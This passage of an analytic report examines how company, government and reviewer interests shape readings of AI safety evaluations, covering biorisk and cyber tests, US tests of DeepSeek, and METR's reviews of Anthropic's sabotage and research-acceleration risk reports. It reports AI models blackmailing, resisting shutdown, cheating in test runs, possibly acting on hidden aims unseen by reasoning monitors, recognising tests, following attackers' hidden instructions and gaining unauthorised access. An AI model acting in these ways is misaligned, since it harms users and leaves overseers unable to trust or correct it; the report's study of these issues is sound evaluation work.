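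There is less evidence about the other parties. No public evidence shows that Google influenced what its researchers concluded about shutdown, and their test of OpenAI's models helped a competitor, although all AI companies may gain when the public worries less about shutdown resistance. Palisade responded to an unwelcome explanation by testing it on a large scale and reported that wording made a big difference. LawAI, a body concerned with regulating AI, overstated a result that suited its interests, though a commentator with no stake could have made the same mistake by reading the chart quickly.

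Atkins, the chair of the advisory board for Google's cloud business, exaggerated the danger even though Google's models were among those that blackmailed most often. This doesn't fit the expectation that people defend the firms they work with. Warnings about unruly agents may help to sell products that control them, but there is no evidence that this was Atkins's reason.

Selection, in which people join institutions that suit the views they already hold, probably explains more than pressure from employers. Sacks distrusted Anthropic's warnings before he discussed the study on television, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that most safety researchers entered the field out of genuine concern. The UK institute allows a small comparison between people with the same employer. One group of staff there wrote the sharpest criticism of research on scheming, and a year later another of its researchers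 helped Lynch find new examples of models misbehaving.

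## Disputes over tests of dangerous capabilities

Capability evaluations avoid much of the argument over motives that surrounded the blackmail and shutdown tests, because a model that completes a cyberattack in a test has shown that it can, whatever made it try. People can still disagree about how much that ability would help a real attacker and why a company chose to publicise it.

### OpenAI's models "on the cusp"

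In February 2025, OpenAI published safety test results for deep research, a version of its o3 model that browses the web and writes long reports. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated the model's biological and chemical risk Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. The next level, High, covered meaningful help for novices. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help, and that it expected them to reach that level soon.

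All six biology tests were sets of questions, mostly about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the scores and chose the rating. OpenAI described its results as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might bring out more ability. That is hard to reconcile with a Medium rating, because if the measured ability was just short of High, the model's true ability might already have been High.

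The rating mattered commercially because OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release only models that scored Medium or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the same group later decided that o3 itself did not reach High. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said he expected some of o3's successors to reach that level (Fortune, 2025). A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which combines deep research with a browser and a terminal that the model can operate (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). The company treated it as High because it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm" (quoted in Semafor, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk*, 2025).

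### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. They include stronger security against theft of the model and classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had decided after its previous release to give its next frontier model these protections regardless of test results, partly to gain practice.

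The most direct test was a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, compared with 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released at the same time) and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic measured the benefit as a ratio to the control score, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had set 2.8 as the highest ratio that kept the risk acceptable, and 5 as the ratio at which a model would add significant risk.

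Opus 4 was therefore under the lower line, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out the need for the new protections. That was reasonable with such small groups, since a control group average of 22% instead of 25% would have raised the ratio to 2.86.

The upper threshold of 5 makes less sense, because a perfect plan would score only four times the control group's average. No model could reach 5 unless scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, is also impossible to meet if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

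Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the new protections. On two virology tasks that the models carried out as agents, a score below 50% was supposed to rule out danger, a score above 80% was supposed to indicate it, and a score in between called for further evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, too high to rule out danger, though Anthropic stressed that both scores were below the upper threshold. Anthropic also based its conclusion about Sonnet 4 on other evidence, including the finding by Deloitte's experts that the model was clearly weaker than Opus 4.

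### Stein-Perlman's critique and the replies

Stein-Perlman, who writes the website AI Lab Watch, made the most detailed criticism of this reasoning. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported strong scores and then concluded that their models were safe enough, usually without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests the company reported, and OpenAI said the fourth was becoming too easy. Yet it did not explain why it judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold, or what result would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was less capable than an expert, or safe even if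 it was more capable.

Stein-Perlman called two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd. One was the ratio of 5. The other required a model to match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions about biological weapons. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17 questions. One expert would beat another about half the time, so that score is already roughly expert level, and a novice might need no more help than that.

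The critique also covered elicitation. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it, though METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind's score on another research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$). Anthropic had planned to allow ten attempts on such tasks for a similar reason, but later counted only one. Wilholt's criterion for bias is a departure from accepted methods that favours the preferred result. By that criterion, an unexplained change like this is better evidence of bias than a high threshold, though Anthropic may have had a technical reason for it.

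Stein-Perlman criticised the companies' arguments, which can be bad even when their conclusions are true. Meta, for example, had used its cyber tests to rule out danger, but other researchers raised the score on one set of tests from 5% to 100% by improving the elicitation. Stein-Perlman still accepted that Meta's model was not dangerous.

One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests require neither long memory nor learning on the job, so a model can pass them and still be little use to an attacker. The same commenter did not understand why Anthropic considered one Claude 4 model potentially dangerous and not the other. Stein-Perlman was also unsure how much was at stake, and doubted that even good tests would change much about what companies released.

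Four days later, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave a more sympathetic assessment in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They agreed that the tests were weak evidence and noted that companies had an incentive to test too little or to underreport. But they concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in its precaution, because weak evidence could not rule the danger out either. They accepted that the fear of helping attackers explained some of the missing detail, but not all of it, since knowing whether a score can exceed 100%, for instance, would not help anyone make a virus.

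### What trials with novices found

Ho and Berg thought settling the matter would probably require people to do physical laboratory work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven companies checked that had reported any trial with people, and its trial went no further than a written plan. Meanwhile, benchmark results were becoming more alarming. METR (2026) notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

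The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues began in June 2025, weeks after the release of Opus 4. Participants in the AI group used then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. About as many people completed the core tasks without AI as with it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models helped most with growing cells, which 69% of people with AI managed, compared with 55% of those without. For assembling DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

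Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. AI gave no advantage on the one test where all participants received the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of the AI's value lay in finding information.

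These trials suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices modest practical help. The results are consistent with both OpenAI's decision not to rate o3 High and Anthropic's refusal to rule out danger. Stein-Perlman was right that the published scores did not justify the companies' conclusions, but those conclusions may still have been roughly correct.

The companies' commercial interests fit the timing of their statements better than the content. Anthropic had already decided to pay for the protections when it conceded that a model might be dangerous, so the admission added little expense. OpenAI placed its models just below High in February, said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was already putting safeguards in place, and rated a new product High in July. This pattern could arise because companies admit danger only when they are ready to manage it, or because their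 models were steadily improving. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The trial did not persuade everyone who was worried. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and comes first, so a trial with novices measures the wrong thing. The objection is substantive, but it also shows how someone can accept a reassuring result and stay just as alarmed by focusing on a different threat. Some evidence suggests that the trial narrowed disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged noticeably after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's estimates. Because they saw both at once, the trial may not explain all of the convergence.

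### Biology in the 2026 reports

By 2026, outscoring experts on written questions no longer distinguished one leading model from another. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22% for experts. In a new virology trial, participants averaged 0.27 without the model and up to 0.68 with it. The ratio, about 2.5, was almost the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, but the two trials set different tasks, so the similarity doesn't show that the models had stopped improving.

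Critical failures are more informative. People working with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3, compared with 6.6 for those working with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could design DNA that assembled correctly or DNA that evaded suppliers' screening, but it could not reliably design DNA that did both. This evidence partly answers Stein-Perlman's complaint, because it shows readers which obstacles remain between the model and a working weapon. It does not establish how low the number of critical failures would have to be to cause concern.

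Reflection AI, by contrast, rated Beam against other open-weight models, so the same virology score could count as a warning at one company and as no material change at another.

### The charge that Anthropic was selling fear

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it warned about the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations. Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI, called this "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to a company announcing that it has built a bomb and then offering to sell people a bomb shelter for $100 million. Altman also suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands, and said that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

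This claim, like Sacks's complaint about the blackmail study, is about motive, and the warning could be both good marketing and true. Altman's own company warned in 2025 that its models might soon help novices make biological weapons, and the same claim could be made about that warning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos Preview and could test the factual part of the dispute. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* says that AISI's job was not to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI had run cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with older ones without relying on Anthropic's choice of baseline.

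AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The harder test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

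AISI also explained why this did not show that the model could break into a well-defended company. The simulated network had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had given it access to the network and told it to attack. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial part.

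Journalists drew opposite conclusions from this evidence. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* led with the completed attack, while Quinn, at the technology site Digit, wrote that the question was still open because AISI could not say how the model would perform against strong defences. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. The two publications have much the same commercial interests, so those interests do not explain the disagreement well.

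Willison (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that AISI's results supported Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. That support is only partial, because AISI used systems that its staff had deliberately made vulnerable and left testing on flaws in real-world systems for later work. Willison also cites Drew Breunig's observation that the model kept doing better as the testers spent more on running it. A single success rate therefore understates what a wealthy attacker could do, but the same spending would help a defender find the flaws first.

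A month later AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress, since two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because no model had done it before.

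AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities doubled every eight months, and shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster rate. GPT-5.5's result makes it hard to dismiss the danger as Anthropic's invention. It also means Anthropic was less exceptional than its limited release might have suggested.

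AISI's tests therefore supported Anthropic's claim of a real advance but did not prove its strongest implication, a threat to well-defended systems. Altman's reading was predictable for a competitor that favoured wider release. Anthropic's reading is harder to predict from its interests, because a limited release gives up sales in exchange for attention and a reputation for caution. Evidence about that trade-off would have to come from the company's internal forecasts or contracts, not from hacking tests.

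### American evaluations of DeepSeek

National interests entered more openly when the US government began to test Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results, among others:

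| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Software and cyber tasks solved | Over 20% more by the best American model |
| Cost of similar performance | 35% less for one American model |
| Openly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% by DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% by American models |
| Agents following an attacker's hidden instructions | 12 times as likely with DeepSeek's most secure model |
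| Inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives repeated | 4 times as many by DeepSeek's models |

The announcement also quoted Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, who called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". He concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The 19 benchmarks could not establish this, because none of them measured the danger of depending on another country. A customer in Brazil or India, where American AI is also foreign, could use the results to choose the safer product but not to assess that danger.

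Parts of NIST's summary also went beyond its measurements. It stated that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the supporting figure concerns a single American model. The test of political narratives covered only the Chinese government's claims. It can show that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese propaganda more often than American models do, but a general comparison of political bias would also need to include misleading claims that favor the US government. The jailbreak result is better supported, though it depends on one common technique, and a business that runs a model itself can add its own filters.

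There is still a good case for the evaluation. DeepSeek's downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so many developers had a practical reason to ask whether its agents would give passwords to an attacker. CAISI included private benchmarks, which a developer cannot easily train for. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight like DeepSeek's, so the comparison was not only between downloadable models and closed ones. The difference between 94% and 8% is also too large to attribute to the tone of a press release.

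National interest most clearly influenced what CAISI tested and how officials presented the results. The President's AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI is also the American industry's main contact in government, and part of its stated role is to advance American leadership in AI. Under these instructions, it could measure everything accurately and still regularly publish reports about the weaknesses of Chinese products.

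### Later tests and the size of the gap

The next major DeepSeek evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, used a plainer measure. Based on tests in April 2026, it put the model about eight months behind the leading models. In July CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a benchmark in which a model is given a known vulnerability and must build a complete attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

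Moonshot had claimed that Kimi K3 performed about as well as the best available American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The joint assessment is strong evidence against that claim for hacking, but it did not cover writing, mathematics or ordinary office work. The British institute's involvement makes the result more credible than one from CAISI alone, since Britain, though a close ally, has less to gain from American leadership. The American models were unnamed, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison or check whether those models were publicly available.

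In Chinese state media, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. This need not contradict CAISI. Two models may score 97% and 100% on an easy test and still be far apart on a hard one, and a lag of eight months can correspond to a large or a small difference in scores. Each side's officials or state press emphasised the measure that flattered their own country, as their interests would predict. But outside Chinese state media, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) had also said, in a September headline, that China was catching up.

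CAISI's measurements support the claim that the Chinese models it tested were behind. Whether that is reassuring depends on the reader's concerns. If cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, a model eight months behind has a little under a third of the leader's capability ($2^{-8/4.7} \approx 0.31$), which an official concerned with national advantage may welcome. Someone more worried about misuse could treat the same lag as an estimate of how soon other models will match the leader's current capability. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights within days of the assessment, and once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer restrict access to a few chosen organisations the way Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

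## The same evidence read by a company and by its reviewers

When a company and its critics disagree about an AI test, they have usually seen different evidence, and that alone may explain the disagreement. Reviews of a company's risk reports allow a closer comparison, because the company publishes its conclusion and argument, and an outside group that has read largely the same material publishes what it thinks the evidence shows. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

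The experiments on partisans were harder to interpret because the participants' beliefs differed before they saw any evidence. These reviews also reduce that problem. Many people at both organisations already took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, so differences in general attitudes are less likely to explain why they read the same survey differently. But neither side has much reason to question an assumption they share.

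### What the reviewers could see

METR still saw less than Anthropic did. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report, a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from its tests, and answers to a checklist of assumptions. METR asked to check those answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview when it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model.

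Access varied a great deal after that. In March 2026 Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. For the review of 20 October, METR had only the internal version of the report. For the work it published on 5 November, METR had about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff at the company for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

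METR also had its own evidence, including measurements of how long a task each model can complete, so some of the disagreements below may come from differences in evidence.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's conclusion | METR's main objection | Anthropic's control over the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk very low, not fully negligible | Agreed | A model could act on bad aims without writing them down | Checked it before publication, changed nothing |
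| March 2026 | Sabotage risk very low, not negligible | Agreed, partly because of weeks of public use | Weak tests of the model's aims and abilities | Could veto or redact; METR reworded one point |
| May 2026 | Risk from automated research very low | Agreed, because of outside evidence | A staff survey could not support the conclusion | Could veto or redact, did neither |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment risk low | Agreed, as a best guess | The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment | Could veto or redact, did neither |
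| 5 November 2026 | Risk from automated research low, speed-up below 2 | Risk low, but threshold plausibly crossed | The public wording understated the speed-up | Could redact non-public information |

### Sabotage risk in the first two reviews

In these reports, sabotage means harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant flaws in safety research or copy itself out of the company's control. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the company's models of summer 2025. It argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

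METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the point about hidden reasoning did not cover simple deception. Training might teach a model to act on a bad aim, or to recognise that it is in a test, without writing any reasoning about it. People monitoring the written reasoning would then find nothing, and the behavioural tests would be less reassuring than they looked. METR considered this unlikely for a model as limited as Opus 4.

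This objection is stronger if developers have penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, because the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. This answer was convenient for the company, and nobody there seems to have checked it closely until METR asked for details. Anthropic then investigated further itself, disclosed that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

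Such exchanges also narrow the disagreement before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report. Readers who see only the final documents will underestimate how differently the two organisations first read the evidence.

In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and directed readers to its review of the first. In that review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it raised two major objections.

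METR reviewed Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals. It expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring the models' abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although it looked for cheating with different methods in each. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from its assessment, but METR marked its own view of that claim as uncertain.

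METR also found little evidence that set an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, which METR did not trust to detect a new and worrying ability. METR said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic could redact secrets from the review and could also veto its publication entirely, though METR hoped to end this general veto in future. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed a veto. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and said that none of its main conclusions depended on the missing detail.

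### The survey of sixteen employees

The next dispute centred on the same survey. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It reasoned that a model unable to replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic could not automate AI research, and it treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to rule much out, so the company relied primarily on the opinions of the 16 employees surveyed.

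The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Three employees first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* makes it possible to follow what happened to the count:

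| Stage | Below the threshold | At or likely to reach it | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic's summary | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". One of the five participants had never directly said this. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but METR objected to counting a missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant issue in its original review, but removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

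The missing answer changes the total by only one. The follow-up matters more, because it moved four or five answers and Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees believe a model meets the threshold, and that one in ten people in each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The survey then records 26 positive answers, 18 from believers and 8 by mistake. If the company questions only those 26 people, it removes the 8 mistakes but doesn't find the two believers who wrongly ticked "unlikely". The new total of 18 is closer to the true 20, but both remaining errors make the model look safer.

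An interest in reassurance would produce this kind of uneven checking, but a careful manager might also do the same on seeing five surprising answers. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure in a direct conversation than in a survey. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed anyone hard, but it had seen only Anthropic's summaries of those conversations.

The answers also gave little assurance. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it could. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any probability.

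Other features of the survey could have nudged staff towards low answers. At the start, they read that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model needed a higher safety level. The table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted, because of its earlier trials with software developers, that people accurately judge how AI affects their work.

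The sample was also small. If the 16 were a random selection of suitable staff and all sincerely answered no, up to about 17% of such staff could still have answered yes. The first set of answers, 5 of 16, is compatible with a share anywhere from 11% to 59%.

Even an accurate survey would have left a gap in the argument, because a model can speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. METR gave the example of AI systems that write all the code and run and analyse all the experiments while people choose the direction. It therefore said it was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

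METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested the model itself, and nobody had credibly reported since the release that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

This case is clearer than the earlier disputes over companies' biology tests because the same reviewer judged the argument and the conclusion separately. The reviewer's agreement helps show that Anthropic's conclusion was correct, but not that the company had good grounds for it when it published. The months of uneventful public use came after the company's decision, so they could not have supported it. They are also better evidence about what customers did with the model than about what it could do inside Anthropic.

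By Wilholt's criterion, the survey looks biased. Neutral wording and a usable range of answers are ordinary conventions in survey research, and Anthropic departed from both in ways that favoured a reassuring result. But some evidence suggests the company did not intend this. It had published the five original answers in the model's system card, and it gave METR the questions and the details of the missing reply.

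### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report, covering models up to 15 July. The *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but maintained that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

The change was a small admission that went against the company's interest in reassuring people. The size of the change is hard to judge, because readers have often treated the two labels as interchangeable. METR's October 2025 review, for example, called the risk of sabotage "low" in its summary and "very low" later.

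Anthropic defended the new rating by arguing that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that misalignment it already knew about would probably do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely. If any of these claims were wrong, it said, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. The report also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

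In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was also that the risk was low. They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

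Two parties can thus agree on a risk rating and still expect very different outcomes as models improve. Safeguards that keep the risk low now may continue to do so, but if the risk is low because the models have limited ability, that reason for reassurance disappears as they improve, and the safeguards will not necessarily be enough to keep the risk low.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback, mostly to wording, and did not alter its conclusions. The review's terms predated the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier.

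### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's August report also revised the threshold for automated AI research. The February argument had depended on whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, while the new one depended on how much AI was speeding up progress, with a doubling as the level to watch for. This addressed part of METR's earlier criticism, since research can accelerate long before AI does all of it. It also replaced employees' opinions about whether a model could do a researcher's job with something the company could try to measure.

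*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's report with the private version that METR read. In public, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

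METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how to describe a number so close to the threshold, and barely about the number itself. Anthropic chose the description that put the models below the threshold.

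Of the five reviews, this one gives the best evidence of a gap between what a company believed and what it told the public. The gap is fairly small, because the public sentence matched the company's private central estimate. But the company did not tell the public how uncertain that estimate was, which may be the most important part for an early-warning threshold. A warning issued only when the central estimate passes the threshold will come late about half the time.

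METR published its own measurements on the same day. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. This lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

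Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple calculation, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. One could therefore honestly summarise the speedup as "about two", counting the whole acceleration, or "not yet two", counting only AI's part.

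Outsiders could not settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say which important evidence was missing. It also wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine them. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement about how to interpret evidence they could not see.

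On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. Its policy counts expected speed-ups as well as observed ones, and Anthropic said it was relying on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. It could therefore concede that it had met the threshold without withdrawing its August statement.

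The company's interests do not clearly predict either statement. In August, staying below the line avoided an awkward announcement. By November, Anthropic was about to go public, which may have made it want to advertise rapid progress but also gave it legal reasons to disclose its risks. METR's findings or new internal evidence may have prompted the change, and the order of events fits both explanations.

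### Which way Anthropic's errors ran

If interests affected Anthropic's readings, its mistakes should mostly make its models look safer. Four of the mistakes METR identified did so. Anthropic first called the pressure on its model's reasoning negligible, summarised the survey too favourably, and described the speed-up as less than twofold when it was plausibly more. It also left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements the survey asked about, which made the employees' answers seem to rule out more than they did.

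One mistake probably overstated the risk. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had problems and that the model was probably less capable than reported. This slightly reassured METR about that skill but made it slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments.

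Four out of five is suggestive but weak evidence of a tendency. If errors were equally likely to go either way, four or more of five would favour a conclusion of safety about 19% of the time, and two of the four concern the same survey. METR was also looking for unjustified reassurance, so it was more likely to find mistakes of that kind.

Preparing for review has exposed at least one omission before any reviewer reached a conclusion. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of unauthorised access, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling material for METR discovered a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

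Anthropic's early interpretation of these incidents was also reassuring. The company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet, not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked back the letter, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

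### METR's ties to Anthropic

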